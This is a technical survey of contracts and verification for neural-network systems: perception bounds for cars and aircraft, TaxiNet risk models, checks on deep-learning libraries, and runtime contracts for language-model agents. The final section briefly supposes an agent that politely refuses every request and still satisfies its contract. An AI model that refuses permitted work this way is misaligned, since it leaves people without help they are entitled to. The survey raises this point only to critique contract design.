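A statistical method can state how likely a network's errors are to stay within given limits, instead of reporting only that the network passed its tests. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to calculate such limits from errors in recorded runs, so that errors in the next run would stay within them with a chosen probability. They then calculated every position the vehicle could reach with errors inside these limits and checked whether any of them was unsafe.

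The limits have to hold for a complete run, because one large error may be enough to cause an accident. If each image were guaranteed separately, 95 per cent confidence over 400 images would require 99.9875 per cent for each image, and the conformal formula would then need at least 7,999 recorded runs. If each complete run counts as one example, the formula gives a limit with as few as 19 runs, though that limit would be very loose.

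The size of the error often depends on the vehicle's position or speed, for example because images blur at high speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed separate limits for different states, and the later paper extended this to systems with more dimensions. In the simplified lane example, suppose errors reach 1.5 metres when the car is within half a metre of the centre but only 0.8 metres elsewhere. A single limit of 1.5 metres would fail, because it would allow an error that large at the edge of the lane. With separate limits, |d − e| is at most 2 near the centre and 1.8 elsewhere, so the car is safe.

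Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hill-climbing car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar. In both cases, the set of reachable positions was much smaller than with an earlier method whose limits varied only with time. As always with conformal prediction, the guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift, such as a change from dry weather to rain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) likewise objects that the guarantees of this family of methods depend on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution.

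### Monitoring needs the true position

Checking whether a pair meets its contract takes about 0.003 seconds, fast enough for a runtime monitor. Such a monitor can detect problems that checking the invariant would miss. In one simulated image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, pointing towards the middle lane. LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the car kept its heading instead of steering right. The estimate violated the contract at any speed, but keeping that heading would have violated the invariant only at a higher speed.

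However, the monitor needs the car's true position, so Astorga and colleagues suggest using the monitor in places with enough additional sensors to measure it. This makes the monitor a tool for test tracks, since a car that always had such accurate measurements could steer by them instead of the network's estimate. Additional modules can also introduce calibration errors of their own, as *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) warns. That paper proposes monitoring the network's internal representations of the sensor data instead, but acknowledges that writing formal specifications for them remains an open challenge.

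Another way to handle the missing ground truth is to reverse the contract. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a network trained to take an estimate and return a set of values that should include the true one. The set missed the true value in fewer than 0.2 per cent of test cases. In a laboratory, a small drone that used these sets landed safely on a pad, while a version without them failed.

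### Correcting the estimate while driving

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the reversed contract to a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. For each estimate, the program works out which true states could have produced it, then steers or brakes as if the car were in the riskiest of them. If the estimated gap to the car in front is 30 metres and the true gap could be anything from 22 to 33, the program acts as if it were 22. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its references end in 2023, so the experiments may be several years old.

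To learn the sets of possible states, they collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in a driving simulator. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters are random, so that running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives a range of possible states. They then simulated all 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the real networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the car in front. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe.

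| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

The corrected car took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than a car with perfect perception. The time matters because a car that always stopped would also avoid collisions.

Miao and colleagues proved that the correction preserves the invariant if the set always includes the true state. On test data from new scenarios, the set included it 91.2 per cent of the time. They found that the true state was outside the set at some point in all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, and they attributed the failures to this. But if about one set in eleven misses the true state, the same probably happened in many of the 33 successful runs, so the proof covers few of them, if any. Those runs are still encouraging as test results.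 The differences between the steering methods suggest that the car's reaction to a wrong set also matters.

The proof also requires that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for the distance to the car in front, because braking hard enough for a gap of 22 metres is also enough for 33. It is doubtful for the position in the lane, because the car has to steer in opposite directions at the two edges. In the simplified example, suppose the contract is |e| ≤ 0.8 and the estimate is 0.2. The true offset could then be anywhere from −0.6 to 1, and the riskiest possibility is 1, the right-hand limit. Acting on that value moves the car half a metre to the left. If the true offset was −0.6, the car ends up at −1.1, outside the limit, whereas acting on the uncorrected estimate would have left it safely at −0.7.

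## Vision-based landing and taxiing of aircraft

In Miao and colleagues' driving simulations, networks that completed every drive in clear weather failed every drive in fog or rain. If a perception contract only limits errors, an operator cannot tell from it beforehand in which weather the network will stay within those limits. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds such conditions to the contract in a study of automatic landing. Researchers studying another airport task, following the centreline of a taxiway, have calculated how likely a network's errors are to lead to an accident.

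### Contracts that include the lighting

The landing system guides an aircraft down a 3-degree slope from a height of 120 metres, about 2.3 kilometres before the touchdown point. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image. The true positions of these points are known, so the system can use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and the direction it is pointing. The aircraft must fly through a series of imaginary boxes that shrink towards the runway. If it leaves them, it must break off the landing.

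For each true state, the contract allows estimates within a ball around the network's typical estimate, as in Hsieh and colleagues' work on lane keeping. Hsieh and colleagues made each ball as large as the steering could tolerate, whereas Li and colleagues base its size on the network's observed errors. Their program uses images from many positions under many lighting conditions, fits a formula for the typical estimate, and chooses a radius that includes a set share of the estimates, for example 91 per cent.

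A second program, DaRePC, then tests whether errors of this size are harmless. It calculates every position the aircraft could reach if each estimate were anywhere inside its ball, and compares these positions with the boxes:

| Reachable positions | What DaRePC does |
|---|---|
| Inside the boxes throughout | Accepts the contract for these starting states |
| Partly outside at some moment | Splits the starting states in two, removes some lighting conditions and learns a new contract |
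| Entirely outside at some moment | Reports a counterexample |

The program removes the lighting conditions in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, but always keeps one nominal condition in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state. Removing conditions shrinks the balls and, with them, the set of reachable positions. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends with either a contract or a counterexample. The proof assumes that the contracts approach the network's actual behaviour as the lighting approaches the nominal condition, and that the system is not exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

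### A precondition found by experiment

In a simulator, Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale) and the angle of the sun to the runway (from about −6 to 34 degrees). For aircraft that start inside a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, DaRePC found a contract after 12 rounds.

Most of the conditions it excluded had a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15, but the border is irregular. At an almost normal brightness of 0.95 to 1.1, the network failed when the sun stood at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare washed out the runway. With the sun at the same angle, the network worked at a brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, which would otherwise have been too dark. An engineer writing limits by hand would probably have set one range for brightness and another for the sun's angle, and missed both cases.

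The remaining conditions serve as a precondition for the landing system. If the aircraft starts inside the box, in one of these combinations of brightness and sun angle, it will stay on course. A pilot could in principle measure both quantities before the approach. However, the precondition covers only what the experimenters varied. Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis with fog and rain, but their published contract does not include fog, rain, or snow on the runway markings.

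They plot the retained conditions but do not state what share of the original range these make up. In a separate test of how contracts shrink, 71,215 of 80,000 sampled images remained after three rounds of removing conditions, and 62,638, or 78 per cent, remained after six. The landing contract took twice as many rounds, so it probably kept a smaller share.

In ten simulated landings under excluded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes eight times. The other two landings succeeded, so the precondition is somewhat stricter than necessary. With a larger range of starting positions, including heights from 100 to 140 metres, DaRePC found a counterexample instead. All 30 simulated landings from those states and conditions failed.

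### How much the landing proof covers

The proof holds only if every estimate is inside its ball. Li and colleagues required this of only 90 per cent of estimates, and 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates satisfied the final contract. They used a standard bound on sampling error to infer the share of all estimates that would satisfy it, but this bound applies only to samples that were not used to fit the contract. With 40,000 samples, reusing them probably makes little difference.

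The missing 7.6 per cent matters more. In 30 new simulated landings under the permitted conditions, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates were inside their balls. An average of about 14 per landing were outside, so the proof's assumption probably failed in most of these flights. All 30 aircraft still stayed in their boxes, and only one left the set of positions that DaRePC had calculated. This is encouraging, but after 30 successes in 30 landings the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

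The second case was a small drone flying through a sequence of gates. The simulator generated realistic camera images of the team's laboratory, with adjustable light and fog. The drone's perception program was so sensitive to light and fog that the team required only 70 per cent of its estimates to meet the contract. After 23 rounds, DaRePC had narrowed the conditions to a region around bright light and clear air. The drone passed all 20 test runs inside that region and failed 19 of 20 outside it.

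Both cases used perception code written for the real machines, but neither involved a real flight, which the team left for future work.

### The weakest assumption about TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and may not turn more than 35 degrees from it.

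In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked out what the network must do to keep the aircraft within these limits, without examining the network or its training images. They looked for the weakest assumption, the condition that every safe network satisfies and no unsafe one does, because a stricter condition would rule out some safe networks.

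In the simplest model, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right of the taxiway, and the borders between these positions are 2.7 metres either side of the centreline. It points left, straight ahead or right, with borders at about 12 degrees either side of straight ahead. The controller takes the network's estimate and issues a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. If the aircraft points to one side after the command, it also moves one position to that side.

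The algorithm first lets the network return any estimate at any time. It marks the states in which the aircraft has broken a limit and works backwards to the estimates that made this unavoidable. Forbidding those estimates leaves the weakest assumption. For this model, the result amounts to a short table of safe commands:

| Position | Heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any |
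| Centre | Left | Straight, right |
| Centre | Right | Straight, left |
| Left | Straight | Straight, right |
| Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Straight | Straight, left |
| Right | Right | Left |

The network's estimate can be wrong as long as it leads to a safe command. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network may also report "centre, pointing right" or "right, straight", because the controller turns left in all three cases. The other six estimates would take the aircraft off the taxiway or past the permitted angle. Developers can test this requirement on single labelled images. The industrial partner used such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

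### A monitor that does not see the true position

A runtime monitor that used this table would need the true position, like the monitor for lane keeping. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. It has seven states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions across the taxiway instead of three, the assumption has 301 states, and the program still generated it in 82 seconds.

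The seven states correspond to the seven rows of the table. The model's aircraft starts in a known position and moves exactly as the controller commands, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the commands alone. An aircraft that behaved like this would not need a camera, because it could start on the centreline and go straight.

A real aircraft drifts, and the monitor would gradually lose track of it. If the monitor can no longer distinguish an aircraft on the left pointing left from one on the right pointing right, no estimate is safe in both cases, because the first requires a right turn and the second a left turn. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption based on estimates alone can permit no estimate at all. Their monitor guarantees safety in the model, but a version for a real taxiway would occasionally need a position measurement from another source.

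When the network violates the assumption, the monitor stops the system. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. To calculate this probability, the team needed to know how often the network makes each kind of error.

### Replacing the network with its confusion matrix

A confusion matrix records, for each true class, how often a network returned each possible answer on a test set. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2023) replaces TaxiNet and its camera with such matrices. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each estimate in each true state. Together with the controller and the model of the aircraft, these probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. PRISM, an existing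 program, can then calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state, however large the network is.

A small invented example has three positions and no headings. The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the network reports "left", one to the left if it reports "right", and otherwise keeps it where it is. The developers have tested the network on 100 images from each position:

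| True position | "Left" | "Centre" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Centre | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Right | 2 | 8 | 90 |

From the centre, the aircraft wrongly moves to one of the edges with probability 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. At an edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.90, stays there with probability 0.08, and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.02. If it starts in the centre, the chance that it has left the taxiway after two steps is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per cent. The chance rises to 1.8 per cent after ten steps and 17.7 per cent after 100.

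The same calculation with the probabilities reported in the monitoring study, which come from 11,108 images, gives much worse results. Without a monitor, the aircraft would have about an 8 per cent chance of breaking one of its limits within two steps, and about a 49 per cent chance within ten. With the monitor, these become the chances of an emergency stop, so the aircraft is safer but still often fails to reach the runway. The chances are high partly because the model is so coarse that two wrong turns are enough to leave the taxiway.

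The closed-loop study also tested a runtime guard, which uses an analysis of the network to reject images that the network is likely to misread. When it rejects an image, the system takes another. The study shows its failure probabilities only in graphs, but some can be recalculated from its published model. The chance of exceeding the permitted angle within two steps is about 1.0 per cent without the guard and 0.4 per cent with it.

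### When errors last longer than one image

The Markov chain assumes that the network's errors in successive images are independent, given the aircraft's true position. This assumption is as doubtful here as it is for pedestrian detectors.

In the three-position example, suppose that the network reports the opposite edge only when there is glare. Glare from one side makes it report "left" wherever the aircraft is, and glare from the other side makes it report "right". Each kind affects 2 per cent of images. The confusion matrix is the same as before. The failure probabilities are also the same if glare occurs at random from one image to the next.

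If glare lasts for the whole run, the 4 per cent of runs that have glare leave the taxiway in two steps, and the other 96 per cent never leave it.

| Steps | Glare changes with every image | Glare lasts for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 4% |

The independence assumption makes the estimated risk 20 times too low for a run of two steps and more than four times too high for a run of 100. Developers therefore cannot treat it as a cautious simplification or correct for it with a fixed safety margin. They also cannot determine which column applies from the confusion matrix alone, because it does not record which images came from the same run.

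The runtime guard also depends on the model's assumption that repeated camera readings are independent. If the guard rejects an image because of glare, a second image a moment later will probably have the same glare. The guard may then keep rejecting images until the aircraft has to stop, or keep wrongly accepting images for the same reason.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, relaxed the assumption for lighting. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They made a separate confusion matrix for each group and calculated the risk over 40 steps, during which the light could change once, halfway through. For comparison, they calculated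 the risk if the light were drawn at random at every step, which is what a single matrix for all images implies.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at every step | Drawn at every step | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The 3 per cent for bright light is far below the 49 per cent in ten steps calculated above, partly because this model excludes the dark images and partly because it distinguishes at least five positions across the taxiway instead of three.

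If half of all runs were bright throughout and the other half dark, the average risk would be 29 per cent, close to the 30.7 per cent from the single matrix. But the single matrix does not show that the system works tolerably by day and fails more often than not in the dark. An operator who knows this can make daylight a precondition.

Watson and colleagues also turned their results into a form of Hoare triple with a fourth part:

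{φ} C {ψ} {ε}.

Here C is a stretch of taxiing in one kind of light, φ and ψ are conditions on the probability distribution of the aircraft's state before and after the stretch, and ε is the largest permitted probability of failure during it. If every kind of stretch preserves the same condition φ and fails with probability at most ε, then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The condition φ serves as a loop invariant.

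Their example has two safe states, with failure probabilities of 0.2 from the first and 0.1 from the second. The condition φ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The risk is then highest when the first state has probability 0.7, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. They give a bound of 0.15, which is slightly too low. With 0.17, the probability of failure is at most 31 per cent over two stretches and at most 84 per cent over ten. The bound grows quickly, so the rule is useful only if each stretch is very safe.

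Within each kind of light, the model still treats successive errors as independent. But on a bright day, worn paint or a wet surface could cause the network to make errors on many images in a row. Developers would have to identify each such cause and collect separate images for it, as they do for the groups in conformal prediction.

Errors can also depend on each other within a single image. The monitoring study's model draws the errors in position and heading separately, whereas Watson and colleagues count them together. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested a similar simplification on other perception tasks with artificial errors. Treating dependent errors as independent made the sets of possible states up to 4.6 times as large, but the probability assigned to these sets was off by at most 4.4 percentage points.

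A Markov model can also use a range for each probability instead of a single number. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* combines such a model with a measurement of how well the model's assumptions hold in a new environment, though its two case studies do not involve aircraft. Ranges can cover dependent errors if the probability of each estimate stays within its range whatever has happened before. This does not help with lasting glare in the three-position example. At the right-hand edge, the probability that the network reports "left" is 1 with glare from one side and 0 otherwise, so the range would have to run from 0 to 1, and in the worst case the aircraft would always leave the taxiway.

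## Contracts for deep-learning libraries and input data

A programmer who builds a neural network must meet many conditions that are easy to write down, even though nobody can specify which images a network like TaxiNet will read correctly. For example, the layers must fit together, training must come before use, and the input must have the scale that the network requires. Programmers mostly build networks by calling ready-made routines from libraries, and the conditions on these calls are preconditions in Meyer's sense.

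### What programmers get wrong

Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, looked for such conditions on Stack Overflow. They collected 51,674 posts containing code about the libraries TensorFlow, scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. They kept questions where both the question and its accepted answer scored above five, then selected 1,565 by hand. When an answer explained how to use a routine that the questioner had misused, they recorded the correct use as a contract. They found 413 contracts, of which 359 were distinct.

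Three of the researchers developed the categories on a tenth of the posts, and two of them then labelled all the posts independently. After they had labelled a tenth, their agreement was 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their disagreements with a moderator, and kappa had risen above 0.8 by the time they had labelled 22 per cent.

| Condition | Share | Example |
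|---|---|---|
| Value of one argument | 28.4% | A shuffling routine needs a fixed seed to give repeatable results |
| Value and order combined, or a choice between conditions | 22.0% | Anyone who chooses a support vector classifier must scale the data first |
| A call that becomes necessary at some point | 16.4% | A layer that produces a sequence needs a special wrapper around the next layer |
| Machine-learning data type | 15.2% | A multiplication accepts only certain number formats |
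| A call that is always necessary | 9.3% | A program that reads files through a queue must start the queue or it will hang |
| Other types, and relations between arguments | 8.8% | Scores and labels must have the same shape |

Conditions on the types and values in a single call make up just over half of the total, and an ordinary precondition can express them. It can also express some rules about the order of calls. For example, if a model records whether it has been trained, the prediction routine can require that it has been. But a precondition cannot express a duty to make another call later, because the programmer has not yet broken any rule when the first call runs. Temporal contract languages can express such duties.

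Khairunnesa and colleagues suggest adding machine-learning types to PyContracts, a Python package that checks arguments and results. They also call for contract languages that can combine conditions on values with conditions on the order of calls. They did not test existing contract languages individually.

Some conditions also depend on the programmer's purpose. One questioner had omitted the wrapper in the third row of the table. The code was correct for one answer per sequence, but the questioner wanted one per item. No check in the library can distinguish these cases unless the programmer states which one they intend.

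About 57 per cent of the violations crashed the program, and 15 per cent made it behave incorrectly without an error message. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because programmers do not ask about faults they do not notice.

### Conditions that no single call reveals

Several of the same researchers built DL Contract, a tool for these silent failures. *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a Keras program for recognising handwritten digits. The program has three mistakes: the pixel values are unscaled, the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is wrong for ten classes, and the last layer uses the wrong activation function, ReLU. It ran for more than five minutes without an error message and reached about 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, whereas a correct version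 reaches 99 per cent.

ReLU is a normal choice for the inner layers. The programmer adds every layer with the same routine, `Dense`, and the call doesn't show whether another layer will follow, so a precondition on `Dense` that forbids ReLU would reject correct programs. DL Contract therefore puts the condition on `compile`, which is called later to prepare the finished model for training. There, a checking function can examine the whole model and find its last layer. If the model has three or more classes, that layer must use softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

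Other properties exist only once training has begun. The training routine, `fit`, returns a record of the loss after each pass through the data, and DL Contract checks this record in a postcondition. One contract checks for overfitting, in which the loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on data kept out of training.

The library's developers write each check as a function marked `@new_contract` and attach it to a routine with `@contract`. People who use the library do not have to add anything to their programs. Slightly shortened, the contract for unscaled data is:

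```
@new_contract
def data_normalization(x):
    if np.max(x) - np.min(x) > 2.0:
        raise ContractException("Data should be normalized")

@contract(x='data_normalization')
def fit(self, x=None, y=None, ...):
```

The precondition is max(x) − min(x) ≤ 2. Pixel values from 0 to 255 violate it, and the full error message includes advice to divide them by 255. In the digit program, the contracts reported all three mistakes within six seconds.

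However, this limit is too strict for standardisation, another common way of scaling data. Standardising shifts and stretches each feature, or column of the data, until its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The highest and lowest values are then at least 2 apart, and exactly 2 apart only if half the values are −1 and half are 1. The contract therefore rejects almost all correctly standardised data.

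The postconditions also don't fit Meyer's rule for assigning blame, because overfitting is rarely a bug in `fit` and usually results from the user's choice of model or data. Violations of these postconditions are useful warnings, but they do not show that the supplier's code is faulty.

### How well DL Contract works

Ahmed and colleagues attached 15 contracts to `compile` and `fit` and tested them on four existing collections of programs.

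| Collection | Buggy programs detected | False alarms in correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOTRAINER | 195 of 203 | 3 of 188 |
| DeepLocalize | 39 of 41 | 10 of 41 |
| NeuraLint | 13 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| UMLAUT | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 259 of 272 | 18 of 257 |

Overall, the contracts detected 95 per cent of buggy programs and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of correct ones. These totals mostly reflect AUTOTRAINER, which supplied about three quarters of the programs and contains only five kinds of training problem. The team wrote a contract for each kind. In the DeepLocalize and NeuraLint programs, which come from Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub, the contracts raised false alarms in 15 of 57 correct programs, or 26 per cent. A programmer who gets false alarms that often may start to ignore the messages.

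Checking the contracts increased the running time by about 15 per cent on average. It added only 1 or 2 per cent to programs that ran for more than 20 minutes, but 35 to 56 per cent to some that took about 16 seconds. Developers can switch the checks off once they have finished writing the program.

Twenty people, mostly doctoral students, tried to find the bugs in three programs. None found any with ordinary Keras, but they found and fixed the bugs with the contract messages. Ninety per cent rated the tool at least 4 out of 5 for finding bugs. After a tutorial, they each wrote three contracts, and 65 per cent described this as easy or very easy. The test favoured the tool, since each program had a bug for which a contract existed.

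### Checking the data before training

DL Contract has to run the program to check its contracts. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) describes a tool that checks some conditions while the programmer is still writing the code. The tool analyses the code to find which data file reaches which routine, loads a sample of the file and tests the routine's preconditions on it. Meijer and colleagues have written 189 contracts for 52 routines.

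One contract requires the features given to a support vector classifier to have similar scales. The largest feature norm (the square root of the sum of a feature's squared values) can be at most 10 times the smallest. Ages of around 40 and incomes of around 40,000 violate this condition because they differ by a factor of about 1,000.

If the program standardises the data first, the tool has to predict the result without running the code, so it uses postconditions for the preparation steps. After standardising n examples, every feature that varies has a norm of √n, so the ratio is 1 and the classifier's precondition holds. This applies Hoare's rule of composition. *iML* (2026), a system that generates machine-learning programs automatically, also uses a contract between the code that prepares the data and the code that builds the model.

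The evidence for the tool is still slight. In 21 programs from the data-science website Kaggle, it found 17 violations in five programs. Seven of the violations depended on the data, all in the same program, and five of these were correct. The other two were warnings that a step for filling in missing values was unnecessary, which appeared only because the sample contained no missing values. Meijer and colleagues did not report how many faults the tool missed.

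Contracts can be even stricter for kernels, the routines that carry out basic calculations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. The right result has a mathematical definition, so developers can specify a tolerance, as they can for a square root. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a format with a precondition, a postcondition, a tolerance and a reference for comparison. Each contract must also come with a faulty implementation that violates it but passes basic tests, to show that the contract catches something those tests miss. One case study covers a Huawei chip that silently reduced the precision of its calculations.

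### Preconditions inferred from a trained network

Developers could also try to work out from a trained network which inputs it can handle. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) does this with a program called DeepInfer. Like Hoare's rule for assignment, DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the result, which in the experiments is that the network's output is at least 0.95. It goes back through the layers until it has a limit for each input feature.

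Suppose a network has a single input x and computes z = 2x + 1, then the output 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The output is at least 0.95 when z ≥ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, so x must be at least 0.97. The rules printed in the paper subtract the constant 1 after dividing by the weight 2 instead of before, so they give x ≥ 0.47, but the output at x = 0.47 is only 0.87.

With two inputs and z = x₁ + x₂, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.94 limits only the sum. DeepInfer uses a least-squares method to derive a separate minimum for each input, which is 1.47 for both. The inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 then violate the minimum for x₂, even though their output is above 0.95.

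DeepInfer counts the violations for each feature and compares them with the average count in a validation set. If the counts for most features are above this threshold, it classifies the prediction as incorrect, and if most are below, as correct. Otherwise it returns "uncertain".

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks that classify rows of tables with 8 to 28 features, such as medical measurements or details of bank customers. They did not test it on images. DeepInfer had a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier method called SelfChecker. DeepInfer checked a whole test set in 0.22 seconds on average.

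These scores are less informative than they appear. The paper's description suggests that recall is the share of the network's correct answers that DeepInfer accepts. The F1 score combines this with precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If so, a program that accepted every answer would have a recall of 1. For the diabetes network that the paper uses as an example, which is right 77 per cent of the time, its F1 score would be

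2 × 0.77 × 1 / (0.77 + 1) ≈ 0.87,

higher than DeepInfer's average, although it would detect no wrong answers at all.

The starting condition is also a poor substitute for correctness. An output of 0.95 is a confident prediction of diabetes, but the patient may be healthy. A correct output of 0.03 for a healthy patient violates the condition. Even an exact calculation would therefore identify the inputs for which the network confidently predicts diabetes, rather than those it classifies correctly.

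### A second model as the precondition

The contracts teams use in practice can be much simpler. *MLOps with Microservices* (2025) describes a maritime project in which "model contracts" list data types, file formats and settings, so that separate teams can build models that fit the same software. A recording of a patient's brain activity can match such a list and still be unsuitable for the network, for instance because the network was trained on recordings from adults and the patient is a child.

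Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023), in *MLGuard*, propose contracts that also cover this kind of mismatch. Their sample contract is for a network that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity:

| Condition | How the program checks it | If violated |
|---|---|---|
| The recording has the expected format | Comparison with a fixed description | Stop with an error |
| The recording resembles the training data | A second trained model, with a confidence threshold of 0.95 | Log a warning |
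| The output probabilities add up to 1 | Addition | Stop with an error |

The second condition resembles the missing precondition of Bottou's object recogniser. To check it, developers train extra models that estimate how likely the recording is to come from a different source, correcting for background features. Like SMIRK's second network, this check is a learned component, and its errors also need measuring.

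The threshold of 0.95 does not mean that the check finds 95 per cent of unsuitable recordings. If it did, but also gave false alarms for 5 per cent of suitable ones, and one recording in 1,000 were unsuitable, about 50 of every 51 warnings would be false. The actual rates are unknown because Wong and colleagues present only a plan, leaving the prototype and its evaluation for later. They acknowledge that their approach cannot formally guarantee safety.

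*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a later contract format, for kernels, that allows some violations. Each clause states what share of measurements may exceed a limit, which is zero for a hard clause and above zero for a soft one. If too many exceed it, the system can record the problem or switch to another kernel. This suits statistical conditions better than a true-or-false check, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

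### An unscaled image and a dark one

Suppose a pedestrian-detection network expects images with pixel values from 0 to 1. One program does not divide the camera's values by 255. Another scales them correctly, but the image shows a dark street, with values from 0.01 to 0.16, and the network misses a person in a black coat.

| Check | Pixel values from 0 to 255 | Dark picture |
|---|---|---|
| Size and number format | May pass | Passes |
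| Range of at most 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Resembles the training data | Probably fails | May pass, especially if the training data include night scenes |
| Output probabilities add up to 1 | Passes | Passes |

DL Contract checks the input range when a program calls `fit`, so the check protects only training. If a programmer trains a network on scaled images and later gives it unscaled ones, catching the mistake requires the same precondition on the routine that makes predictions.

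Developers could require a minimum brightness to reject the dark picture, but this would also reject dark pictures that the network reads correctly, and it would not help with glare. The landing system's irregular limits on brightness and sun angle show how poorly a simple threshold can fit a network's failures.

A program that passes the exact checks has the same kind of guarantee as a caller who has tested that x ≥ 0. Its data have the required format and range, and the parts of the model meet the conditions the library's developers wrote down. This rules out mistakes like those in the digit program. But none of these conditions concerns pedestrians, so they can all hold even when the network misses one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends contracts that also cover sensor quality, distribution shift and uncertainty, but treats them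 as a record of assumptions and intended properties, not as formal guarantees by themselves.

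## Contracts for language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and a language-model agent is a program that acts on what the model writes. If the model writes a request to search a database or make a payment, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text for the model's next step. An agent that gives financial advice has to handle whatever a customer types, and many replies to the same question are acceptable, so developers can't list every permitted input or correct output. They usually describe the desired behaviour in a prompt, which is instructions in ordinary language, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

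Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposed adding a contract that a separate program checks at every step:

| Part | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The state before the agent starts | The customer has logged in |
| Invariants, hard | Every state | The agent reveals no personal data |
| Invariants, soft | Every state, with lapses allowed | The tone stays professional |
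| Governance policies, hard | Every action | Spending stays within a limit |
| Governance policies, soft | Every action, with lapses allowed | Replies arrive promptly |
| Recovery mechanisms | What follows a soft violation | The program asks the model to try again, then calls a person |

An agent breaches the contract if it violates a hard condition even once, but it may violate a soft condition if it returns to compliance soon enough. Bhardwaj defines the postcondition as the set of final states that satisfy the invariants, so the contract limits how the agent behaves without stating what it must achieve. An adviser that politely refused every request could satisfy the contract, unless it included a condition about being helpful.

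### Satisfying a contract with probability p

A model can give different replies to the same text, so Bhardwaj requires compliance only with a stated probability. Let H(t) be the share of hard conditions that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft ones. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if, whenever the preconditions hold,

P(H(t) = 1 at every step) ≥ p, and

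P(each time S(t) < 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p.

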